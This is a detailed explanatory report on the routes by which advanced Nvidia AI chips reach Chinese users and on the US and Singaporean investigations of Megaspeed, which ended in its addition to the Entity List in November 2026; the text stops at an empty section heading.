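A Chinese company that wants to use an advanced AI chip can have one shipped into China, buy one through a foreign subsidiary, or rent remote access to one in a foreign data center. News reports often confuse these routes. In late 2025 The Wall Street Journal described how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips operated by a company in Jakarta. The chips were in Indonesia, and lawyers considered the arrangement legal, according to 3DTested. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, however, reported that the chips "made their way to China".

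### Shipping chips into China

Sending an advanced AI chip to China requires a US license, even if it ships from a third country such as Malaysia. After BIS restricted the A100 and H100 in October 2022, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers, and BIS restricted those in late 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. The United States began allowing some H200 sales to China in December 2025. Erich Grunewald, who writes about chip smuggling, estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. An H200 in China may therefore be there lawfully, but a Blackwell chip almost certainly is not, because Blackwell has always needed a license and President Trump has said that he does not want China to have it.

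Smugglers often ship chips first to a country where the sale is unrestricted. Nvidia makes this easier by selling most of its data center chips through distributors and server makers, so it may not know the final buyer. According to Tom's Hardware, US authorities have uncovered schemes in which companies misdeclared shipments, bought through shell companies, or removed chips from servers after an inspection. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes similar methods in Justice Department prosecutions, including relabeling goods and shipping them through Southeast Asia.

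The largest recent case for comparison involves Super Micro, an American server maker. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged one of its co-founders with smuggling AI servers to China, a charge that is unproven. A Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received at least $2.5 billion of the servers. Grunewald points out that these would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. An order that size from a little-known company should have raised the question of where the servers would run.

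Megaspeed was also little known before it began buying billions of dollars of chips. Unlike OBON's reported purchases, Megaspeed's came with large data center leases and a known major customer, Alibaba. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into possible export violations by Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

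### Selling to Chinese-owned companies abroad

Since 17 November 2023, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad, so an unlicensed delivery is illegal even if the chip never enters China.

This rule does not cover sales inside the United States, because a sale from one American company to another is not an export. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) describes two such buyers with Chinese parents. Aivres, which sold Speedmatrix many of its servers, is the best documented Chinese-owned buyer in California. Legal experts told The New York Times that Aivres could buy Nvidia chips freely because it is based in California and records its sales as a US company, although its parent, Inspur, is on the Entity List (*A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, 2025). Aivres still had to follow export rules when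 it shipped servers abroad, but it did not need a license to send them to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent.

Megaspeed's nationality therefore matters a great deal. Nvidia's compliance team concluded that Megaspeed's sole owner and operator was a company based outside China "with no China shareholders". Corporate documents listed Megaspeed's director, Tan Yong Pong, as the owner of its parent, Swiftdata. But business records and Tan's social media account placed him in Shanghai. A human resources manager at the Singapore office told a reporter that Tan was never there, that most of the company's directors were based in China, and that most of its clients were Chinese. China's central government and several local governments are among the owners of Megaspeed's former parent, 7Road.

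None of this proves that Megaspeed had a Chinese parent after 2023. A Singapore company can have a Singaporean owner who lives in Shanghai, and it can serve Chinese clients without being Chinese itself. US investigators have looked into whether Megaspeed was Chinese in practice, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). If they established that its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, unlicensed deliveries of advanced chips to the group after November 2023 would have broken the rules, even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia. Megaspeed says that it is based in Singapore and complies with US export controls.

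### Renting chips over a network

Before the rule of 19 November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips abroad if the chips' owner was not Chinese. The New York Times notes an exception for arrangements made on a Chinese company's behalf, which is why Alibaba's large prepayments to Megaspeed matter.

The dealings with Alibaba are strong evidence that Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese users, but not that it broke the law. They also give an ordinary explanation for some of Megaspeed's purchases, since serving a customer as large as Alibaba would require many chips.

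Rented chips may be inside China. Grunewald reports that Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers located in China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, someone must have brought the servers into China before Moonshot rented them.

### What the trade records show

In December 2025, Bloomberg estimated that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from its founding in 2023 to November 2025. Bloomberg based the estimate on Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by Big Trade Data, according to Cryptopolitan. The records implied a total of about 136,000 chips, or roughly $34,000 per chip. More than half were Blackwell chips.

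The New York Times published an entry from these records. It shows that Speedmatrix imported $25.4 million of servers from Aivres on 27 June 2024, by air from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The entry also lists the two companies' addresses, a tariff code and a product description that mentions H800 chips.

The newspaper's total was lower than Bloomberg's. Using records from ImportGenius, another trade data platform, the newspaper found that Speedmatrix had received more than 200 shipments, worth almost $2 billion, between June 2024 and June 2025. Bloomberg later put Megaspeed's imports in November 2025 at about $787 million. Subtracting that from Bloomberg's $4.6 billion estimate leaves about $3.8 billion for the earlier period, nearly twice the newspaper's figure. Some of the difference is probably because Bloomberg included Indonesia and the newspaper focused on one subsidiary. The databases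 may also have captured different shipments.

Even the lower figure is large for a company that had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. But Megaspeed's accounts show almost $3 billion in assets a year later, which supports the general scale of both estimates.

Import records show what a company declared when goods entered a country, but not whether it installed the servers, who used them, or whether it later sent them elsewhere. A smuggler could describe Nvidia servers as something else when exporting them, and a server that moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could appear in the import records twice. The records are therefore good evidence that Megaspeed bought billions of dollars of restricted hardware, but not that it diverted any. Bloomberg's 2025 investigation found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025).

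### Unopened boxes and quiet offices

In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data center at Sedenak Tech Park in Malaysia because the agency was suspicious of how much the company was buying. Three people familiar with the visit told The New York Times that officials were concerned to find Nvidia equipment still in boxes. A company can ship boxed servers elsewhere after an inspection much more easily than servers that are already wired up and running.

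A simpler explanation is also possible: Speedmatrix had been receiving large shipments for only about three months and may have been waiting for space, power or cooling. The people who described the visit said officials suspected, without conclusive evidence, that some of the chips had gone to China.

The newspaper's reporters visited sites in four countries and interviewed more than 30 people. They found two employees at Megaspeed's office in Singapore. The address on Speedmatrix's shipping records led to a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign. Speedmatrix's office in a Johor shopping mall had reflective windows and fingerprint scanners. A woman there who said she was an administrator replied "It's not clear" when asked what the company did.

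A company that rents space in other companies' data centers does not need many office workers, but the reporters' visits left them with little information about a business that had bought almost $2 billion of chips. They did not count the chips in any data center, so they could not tell whether any were missing. Aaron Bartnick, a technology security official in the Biden administration, told the newspaper that Megaspeed raised "many red flags" that should have made Nvidia question the sales.

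### Nvidia's inspections

Nvidia is better placed than reporters to track its chips because it can compare what it finds at a site with its own and its partners' sales records. It also has a commercial interest in what it finds. The company has always said that it found no evidence of diversion, but its descriptions of what it checked have changed.

| Date | What Nvidia said | What it left unclear |
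|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Employees visiting that week had found no evidence of diversion | How many chips they saw |
| Mid-November 2025 | The chips that its partners shipped to Megaspeed were where they should be | Which shipments this covered |
| Mid-December 2025 | It had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again | How many it had still not found |
| By November 2026 | Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had "counted every one" | The total, and where the chips were |

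In October 2025 Nvidia also described Megaspeed as "a small commercial cloud". This is hard to reconcile with reports that it was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

Nvidia gave US officials inventory details showing that its teams had seen only a few thousand Blackwell chips at Megaspeed's data centers, according to Cryptopolitan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. If Blackwell made up more than half of the 136,000 chips by number, Megaspeed had imported at least 68,000 of them, and tens of thousands must have been somewhere else. An Nvidia official said that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the quantity in storage matched the number not seen at the data centers.

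Megaspeed had a plausible reason to keep chips in storage. It completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a Biden-era permit system for Southeast Asia was due to begin. A buyer expecting that system would have wanted the chips delivered early, even without room for the servers. Running 68,000 Blackwell chips in racks of 72, at about 120 kilowatts per rack, would take about 113 megawatts, more than the 96 megawatts Megaspeed leased from YTL in May 2025. So the chips may have arrived before there was anywhere to run them. This makes large warehouse stocks believable, but it does not show that the missing chips were among them.

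### The gap of 50,000 chips

The most widely repeated figure in the case is a gap of 50,000 chips, but reports differ on what it measures. Grunewald writes that Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips and could not find the rest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, describes Bloomberg's finding differently, writing that Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and that the count was 50,000 too low.

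A shortfall of 50,000 chips in a physical search would mean that Nvidia could not find them. The same shortfall in a sales count could mean that Nvidia did not know its partners had sold them. That would be a serious weakness in Nvidia's oversight, but the chips might have been in a Malaysian data center all along.

If the customs estimate is right, the available figures fit the sales count better. At most 68,000 of the 136,000 chips were older than Blackwell, and Nvidia saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips in data centers. Its staff therefore cannot have seen 86,000 chips there, and would have had to find the rest in warehouses. If Nvidia made its count before the 17,544 chips that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 arrived, those chips could account for about a third of the gap.

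Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data center operators. Stanciuc reports that two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this to Bloomberg. Megaspeed may have moved its servers, or Nvidia's list may have been wrong. Either way, the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on Nvidia's word alone. Megaspeed's largest landlord has since dropped it as a tenant, so even an accurate list from 2025 may no longer show where the chips are.

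The evidence indicates that Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's chips were incomplete in late 2025, but it does not establish that 50,000 chips went to China. Nvidia may have completed its records since then, but it has not published a count that others could check.

### Chips that arrived after Nvidia's ban

Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, and Evertiq reports that US authorities also say Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. Yet Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. Nvidia's spokesman said the Commerce Department had allowed Nvidia to send parts and replacements to Megaspeed after the ban, but this delivery seems too large to be spare parts.

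The shipment closely matches Speedmatrix's $804 million order of July 2025 for 249 GB300 modules. If each module was a full rack of 72 chips, the order came to 17,928 chips at about $44,850 each. The November shipment contained about 98% as many chips, at almost exactly the same price per chip. The match strongly suggests that Speedmatrix received most of its order. The seller may have bought the chips from Nvidia before the ban, or the ban may not have applied to Nvidia's partners.

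Nvidia's earlier statements are compatible with a voluntary ban that it had not made public, but they gave no hint of one. In October 2025 Nvidia confirmed to The New York Times that Megaspeed had not placed new orders for months, but did not explain why. The next month it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed and had been told no.

The November imports were not necessarily illegal, because the license requirement for Malaysia was a year away. The records show that Megaspeed could still obtain Nvidia's best hardware after Nvidia had supposedly stopped supplying the company, which is a different problem from smuggling.

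### Claims about smuggling from unnamed people

The most direct allegations come from unnamed sources. The Information, citing people familiar with a related Chinese company, reported that Megaspeed either rented its chips to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia or "physically shipped them into China". This wording leaves open whether any chips were shipped to China.

Two people who know Alice Huang told the same publication that she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. It is unclear how many of these chips, if any, were among Megaspeed's purchases. Even if all 136,000 chips in Bloomberg's estimate had gone to China, more than 100,000 would have had to come from somewhere else. Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling chips. Alice Huang did not respond to a request for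 comment from The New York Times in 2025.

Such accounts give investigators a reason to look further, and the people who gave them may know things that are not in any public record. But the accounts include no serial numbers, dates or routes that an outsider could check.

### Blackwell hardware in Shanghai

The strongest public evidence of restricted chips in China concerns a Shanghai data center called the Yangtze River Delta Project, which reports have linked to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. Bloomberg had already found in 2025 that a Chinese company was using Megaspeed's branding and advertising jobs near the site that involved working on restricted Nvidia chips. In a 2024 presentation to investors, Megaspeed also mentioned a large computing cluster in "a specific area", without saying where.

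Two companies' loan documents later showed that Blackwell hardware was at the site. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report of 27 November, reports that Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack to secure a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). Documents submitted to Chinese regulators that month give the rack's serial number. It also reports that Shanghai Kezhan described a GB200 server at the site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. Kezhan also listed 32 servers with H200 chips, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026).

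Jensen Huang once claimed that these Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle. A GB300 rack is about two meters tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms.

Bloomberg looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had built it. Gigabyte said on 30 November that it had shipped the rack as a sample to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 with the required export license, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). Gigabyte has not published the license or explained how the rack got to Shanghai. The license may have been Taiwanese, since shipments to a Malaysian buyer without a Chinese parent generally did not need a US license at the time. Either way, permission to ship the rack to Malaysia would not cover sending it on to China.

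If Gigabyte's account is accurate, someone moved the rack from Malaysia to China within about a year. The move would have violated US export rules unless BIS had issued an undisclosed license. It would also show that the route officials worried about was practical, even for equipment this large.

The connection to Megaspeed is much weaker. The reports do not name Gigabyte's Malaysian customer, and Bloomberg says that nothing it has seen shows Megaspeed sending Nvidia hardware there. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". A shared location or business relationship does not show who moved the rack, though it could help investigators decide where to look.

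None of these reports from November and December 2026 documents a specific shipment by Megaspeed into China. The Shanghai filings come closest, because they identify a rack by its serial number and place it in China. To link the rack to Megaspeed, investigators would need the name of Gigabyte's customer and records of what that customer did with it.

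## The investigation and the delay before the listing

US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. By the summer of 2025 they had asked Nvidia for its sales records, inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. Commerce waited another 17 months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, and administration officials have given different reasons for the delay.

### The official timeline

The US Departments of Commerce and Justice gave the government's account in *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), which they issued on the night of 16 November 2026 and Justice posted on its website the next morning. They wrote that they do not usually comment on open investigations but wanted to address "inaccurate information" in public reporting. They did not say which reports they meant.

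Commerce opened the case in 2024, after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. The BIS official's visit to Megaspeed's Malaysian data center that September was probably part of the same inquiry, although the departments do not mention it. In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The indirect sales mattered most, because Megaspeed's group bought many of its servers from other manufacturers. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

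Nvidia may have known of the government's interest well before then. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that US authorities had asked in late 2024 for records related to Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). He did not say which authority asked.

The end-use check took place on 24 June 2025. The US departments called it an "enforcement action" and wrote that BIS agents conducted it "in conjunction with" Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed Alice Huang. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs described a voluntary check that BIS carried out with Huang present. Singapore police interviewed her the same day as part of their own case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) also points out the difference between the two accounts. Both can be true if BIS agents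 and Singapore police each questioned her.

Singapore described the inspection as "voluntary", which suggests it was limited, since agents on a voluntary visit see only what the company agrees to show them. Most of the group's known data center space was in Malaysia, so a visit to its Singapore premises could not have established where the chips were. Neither government's statement describes what the agents found.

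After the check, Justice "took the lead role in the criminal investigation". The departments gave no date for this change.

### Nvidia's emails and the pause at Commerce

*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a less orderly account that The New York Times had published a week before the joint statement. In August 2025, Teter emailed the BIS agents working on the case and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. Kessler reports to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

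The agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded his emails to Kessler. Hours later, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book", according to an unnamed Commerce official cited in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Some officials still thought that Teter had breached procedure by contacting the agents, and that this might compromise the case. At the Justice Department's request, Commerce then paused its inquiry, and Justice took over.

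Lawyers for a company often talk to investigators who have asked for its records. Teter's emails stood out because he cited the head of the agency, which agents could have taken as pressure from their superiors.

A Commerce spokesperson replied that the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and had acted by the book. Commerce officials also said that Kessler had neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered in their work, according to yam News, a Taiwanese news portal. This denial does not address whether Kessler had told Nvidia that it could approach the agents, which he could have done without instructing them.

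Newtalk, another Taiwanese outlet, lists Bloomberg as well as The New York Times among the news organizations that reported a pause after Teter's emails. It interprets the joint statement as a rebuttal of those reports, but the departments did not deny most of what the newspapers had reported.

| Question | Joint statement | Press reports | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did Justice take over? | After the check of June 2025 | Later in 2025, after the August emails | No |
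| Did Commerce pause its work? | No mention of a pause | Yes, at Justice's request | Not directly |
| Why did the case move? | Presented as the next step after the check | Some officials feared that the emails had tainted the case | Yes |
| Is anyone still investigating? | Justice leads, and BIS works with it | Justice is running a criminal inquiry | No |

Part of the confusion comes from treating the Commerce and Justice inquiries as one. Commerce can pursue an administrative case, which may end in a fine or the loss of export privileges, while Justice pursues a criminal one. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Lutnick that Commerce had suspended its administrative inquiry after Justice requested the case. By her account, the government kept investigating after Commerce stopped.

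The two accounts differ on why the case moved. If the newspaper's dates are right, BIS agents were still running the case in August, two months after the check, so the check did not lead directly to the handover. That would make the official account look incomplete, but it would not show that the emails caused the change. Prosecutors may have decided that the case was serious enough to take over. If the emails did prompt the Justice Department to step in, they worked against any hope Nvidia had of ending the investigation, because they moved the case from the agency it had approached to prosecutors who could bring criminal charges.

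The senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees have opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. They are asking, among other things, whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce influenced the Megaspeed inquiry, as Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reports. Seeing the emails and Justice's request to Commerce, with their dates, would settle much of that question.

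### Why Megaspeed stayed off the list

The pause alone does not explain why Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List. The legal standard for a listing is low, and in September 2025 BIS listed the NetForward companies with a one-sentence explanation. By then, BIS agents had been investigating Megaspeed for about a year. A lack of evidence is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the delay.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay. "Many other departments were pushing for this, and Commerce had the pen," he said on CNBC on 13 November 2026, the day after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia. He presumably meant that BIS, part of Commerce, drafts and publishes the listings, so no company could be listed until Commerce acted. According to Newtalk, the Financial Times had reported that Treasury and the State Department both wanted Megaspeed listed.

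The rules of the End-User Review Committee give other departments more power than Bessent's remark implies. Any member can propose a listing, and a majority vote is enough to add a company. The committee must vote within 30 days after its chair circulates the proposal, unless all members agree to wait. A department that loses the vote can appeal to more senior interagency bodies and finally to the president. Treasury joins the committee only for some cases, but State is a regular member and could have made a formal proposal. The public record does not show whether it did. The other departments may have pressed Commerce only informally, Commerce may have used its position as chair to hold up a proposal, or the dispute may have reached the White House and stopped there.

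President Trump's comments suggest that he knew of Lutnick's reasons. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* reports that Trump said he understood both sides and that Lutnick was simply being careful not to upset China. On 16 November, Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it," according to Public Trust Tracker. That night, the two departments praised the "excellent work" of Commerce under Lutnick in their joint statement.

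Diplomatic caution, the reason Trump gave for the delay, is the best-supported explanation, although he was defending a member of his cabinet when he gave it. Megaspeed is a Singapore company, but listing it could still have angered China because Alibaba was a major customer. The explanation also fits US policy at the time. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, the United States suspended for a year a new rule that had extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The next month it began allowing some H200 sales to China, and Trump visited the country in May 2026. Nvidia has said that it asked the government in 2025 whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed and was told no.

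Lutnick is due to testify at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 17 December, according to EconoTimes' *Blanche Denies Justice Department Probe Into Lutnick Over Nvidia Export Controls* (2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 6 December that the Justice Department was not investigating Lutnick.

Senators of both parties had been pressing Commerce. Tom Cotton, a Republican, asked the department in October 2025 to investigate the diversion allegations, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Commerce had opened its inquiry the year before but did not publicly confirm the details until the joint statement. In her November 2026 letter, Cantwell accused the department of delaying restrictions despite warnings from other agencies. She argued that the delay, together with Chinese companies' access to data centers abroad,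 had put America's technological lead at risk. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, proposed a bill that would have given Commerce 30 days to decide on a listing.

Pressure grew sharply after reports that Jensen Huang had an affair with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of having worked for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies the espionage allegations, and yam News reported in mid-November that the Justice Department had not determined whether she was an intelligence officer. After the reports, senators' focus shifted from a technical question about export licensing to why the government had left a suspected spy's former company free to buy chips.

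### Whether a listing would have hurt the criminal case

Prosecutors might also have wanted Commerce to delay the listing. The Justice Department reportedly asked Commerce to pause its inquiry, and it could have had similar concerns about a listing. Neither Trump nor the two departments, in their statement, gave this as a reason for the delay.

When a company is listed, it and everyone who deals with it learn that the government suspects it of something. Employees may delete records or leave for countries where US investigators cannot reach them, and anyone holding diverted chips has a reason to move them. The company also has less to gain from cooperating once it has lost access to its suppliers. BIS has to publish a reason for the listing, and defense lawyers could later use any difference between that reason and the prosecutors' case.

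Most of these risks depend on the company not knowing it is under investigation. Megaspeed knew by 24 June 2025, when BIS agents arrived and Singapore police took Alice Huang's passport. The US investigation became public that October. Anyone who wanted to destroy records or move chips had plenty of warning without a listing. BIS could also have kept its published reason as short as the one for NetForward, which would have given defense lawyers very little they could use.

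BIS has listed companies during criminal investigations before. In March 2016 it put ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List while federal investigators were examining its sales to Iran. It then issued a temporary license that let ZTE keep buying American goods, and extended the license as ZTE cooperated. ZTE pleaded guilty a year after the listing. The listing gave officials leverage because ZTE needed their permission to stay in business.

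Megaspeed's group imported its large shipment of GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after the check. If BIS had listed Speedmatrix along with its parent that summer, the suppliers would have had to consider whether they needed a license, and the companies might never have received the chips. Prosecutors may have thought it was worth waiting so they could follow the shipments, but the government has not said so.

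Protecting the criminal case could justify waiting for some weeks or months in 2025, while agents were collecting records and Alice Huang was still in Singapore. It does not explain the rest of the delay well, because she left Singapore in February 2026 and Commerce listed Megaspeed nine months later, while the criminal investigation was still open.

### The decision on 23 November

Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November 2026, and Commerce posted the listing a few hours later, before businesses opened in Asia. One possible explanation for the timing is that the administration paired the two decisions, bringing back a chief executive whom Trump favored while punishing the customer that had embarrassed him.

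Some evidence beyond the timing supports this. Trump publicly called for Huang's return and assured Nvidia's board that it would pose no threat to national security. Nvidia said that its board had received input from senior government officials (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). The administration was therefore involved in both Huang's return and the listing. Listing the companies that day also gave it an answer to anyone who thought his return showed a lax attitude toward China.

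However, these reports do not describe a bargain, or any official saying that one decision depended on the other. Huang's return is also unlikely to have prompted the listing, which took preparation. Officials had to gather names, aliases and addresses for seven companies in three countries, and the review committee had to approve them. Officials had probably begun this work by the time Nvidia's board ruled out bringing Huang back, less than a week before the listing, though they could still have chosen which day to publish it.

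Commerce was also losing control of chip policy by this point. In an unusual statement about its own regulation, the department said that the remote-access rule of 19 November was "written by and at the direction" of the Treasury and the National Security Council. This suggests that the officials who had wanted Megaspeed listed were prevailing in the days before Huang's return. Trump had left the previous week for a series of summits in Asia, and officials who were worried about China's reaction may have preferred to wait until he had met the region's leaders.

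The scandal is the most likely link between the two decisions. Huang briefly lost his job over it, and it made leaving Megaspeed off the list much harder to defend. It is unknown whether anyone coordinated the announcements, but the listing would probably have followed within weeks even if Huang had stayed away.

### Singapore's investigation

Singapore's case began separately and concerns its own laws. In February 2025, police and customs officers started investigating Megaspeed, the people who controlled it and several other companies, suspecting false declarations in the purchase of servers. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that no other country asked for the investigation and that Singapore first learned of US interest in Megaspeed on the day of the check in June. By then, BIS and the Singapore police had both been investigating Megaspeed for at least four months, apparently without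 sharing information.

The companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether someone then sent the servers on to another country, contrary to what the companies had declared in Singapore. US investigators are asking a similar question, but the offense is different. Singapore does not enforce US export controls, so a shipment to China would matter to its police mainly as evidence that a company had lied.

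The police could not answer the question from Singapore's records alone. They needed documents from the countries where the servers came from and ended up, and especially from Super Micro, which the ministry says gave only limited cooperation. Singaporean officials asked US authorities for help on 7 July 2025 and have repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times since September 2025, but they say they have received little help.

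US prosecutors may not have wanted to share evidence with Singapore while they were preparing their own smuggling case against a Super Micro co-founder. Whatever the reason, Singapore's investigators lacked records that could have shown whether Megaspeed's declarations were true.

Police kept Alice Huang's passport for eight months so she would remain available. They returned it on 26 February 2026, after deciding they had too little evidence against her over the declarations, and she left the same day. They had not investigated her for espionage. The ministry's statement does not mention any US request to keep her in Singapore, although the US Justice Department was by then leading a criminal investigation of the company she had run.

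Prime Minister Lawrence Wong defended the decision the day after the US listing. "We took her in, we investigated her," he said, but police released her because there was "no basis for further prosecution", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Asked whether the United States had helped enough, he said, "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming."

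Wong also said that Singapore did not want companies to use it to get around US controls. His government is working with Washington on sharing information and on a mechanism that would let the United States "do its own enforcement". He did not explain how this would work. The two governments are still trying to establish who ultimately used the chips that Megaspeed bought and whether documents about the transactions are genuine. They were still discussing this in late November 2026, which suggests that neither had a full answer when Commerce listed the company.

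### Charges and arrests

No prosecutor in either country had announced charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang by early December 2026. In the joint statement, the US departments promised to pursue Megaspeed for any crimes it might have committed. They also said 17 defendants had been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump, but did not connect any of these cases to Megaspeed.

On 6 December Blanche said that the Justice Department had "absolutely" no evidence that Nvidia or Jensen Huang had committed a crime, according to ABC News' *Blanche* (2026). The investigation of Megaspeed remains open, and a finding that a customer had diverted chips would not by itself make Nvidia guilty of anything.

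Singapore has brought charges in other server cases. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 and a fourth person in April 2026. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) announced further charges in July 2026 and reported that assets worth more than S$56 million had been seized or frozen. The offenses include fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The Ministry of Home Affairs discusses these prosecutions separately from Megaspeed, which it says is still under investigation.

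Six other people are under investigation with Megaspeed. The ministry has not named them, and none has been in Singapore since the investigation began. Bloomberg has reported that Alice Huang is in China, but Reuters could not determine where she was. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so if she is there, American prosecutors probably could not bring her to trial even if they charged her.

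## What the Entity List rule requires

BIS filed the rule listing the seven companies at 4:15 p.m. Washington time on 23 November 2026. It took effect that day, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the rule requires a license to supply any of the seven companies with any item subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of denial.

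### How the committee made its decision

To add the seven companies, the End-User Review Committee needed only a majority vote and "specific and articulable facts" suggesting a significant risk. The Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) to describe the grounds on which a police officer may briefly stop someone without enough evidence for an arrest. That case does not bind export officials, but it gives a sense of the standard, which is more than a hunch and much less than proof.

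The EAR also give examples of conduct that can justify a listing, including supporting terrorism, obstructing end-use checks, and creating a risk of export violations. The last is closest to the reason BIS gave for listing Megaspeed.

BIS did not have to warn the companies beforehand. Advance notice would have let them stock up on equipment before the license requirement began.

### The first additions since October 2025

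The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not added anyone to the list for more than 13 months. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), which made its previous additions, took effect on 8 October 2025 and listed 26 companies or other parties and three addresses. Nineteen of the 29 entries were in China, nine in Turkey and one in the United Arab Emirates. Many of them concerned American electronics found in drones used by Iran-backed groups. The November 2026 rule was much smaller, named no company in China and concerned AI computing.

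*Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the pause as a sharp break with years of US policy. CSIS argues that the list loses value when it stops growing, because buyers who want to avoid the controls keep switching to new intermediaries. Megaspeed's group, for example, received its large shipment of GB300 chips a month after the October additions.

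BIS was still enforcing and revising the list. CSIS found that six of the seven US export enforcement actions in the first part of 2026 involved Entity List violations. 日本時事新聞 checked the titles of BIS's 2026 rules and found that two issued in August shortened the list. One removed a Turkish company, and the other removed two addresses of a Hong Kong company.

Also unlike the October rule, the November rule has no entries for addresses alone. An address entry can cover any company that uses the address, which helps when buyers keep forming new companies at the same office, but it can also catch uninvolved businesses. If Swiftdata's registered address had been listed, the interior design firm there might have needed a supplier with a US license to buy a computer. The firm is not on the list, but a supplier who screens orders by address may still ask about the match.

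### Shipments already on their way

BIS made an exception for some goods that were in transit when the rule took effect. A shipment could continue under the old terms if it met three conditions:

- The supplier was filling an actual order.
- The goods were already aboard a carrier and on their way to a port on 23 November.
- The delivery would be complete by 23 December 2026.

The exception preserves only the permission a shipment already had. It is more useful for ordinary equipment than for AI chips, because four days earlier BIS had begun requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. A supplier who needed a license under that earlier rule still needed one even if the shipment qualified for the exception.

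### Example: a spare part from the United States

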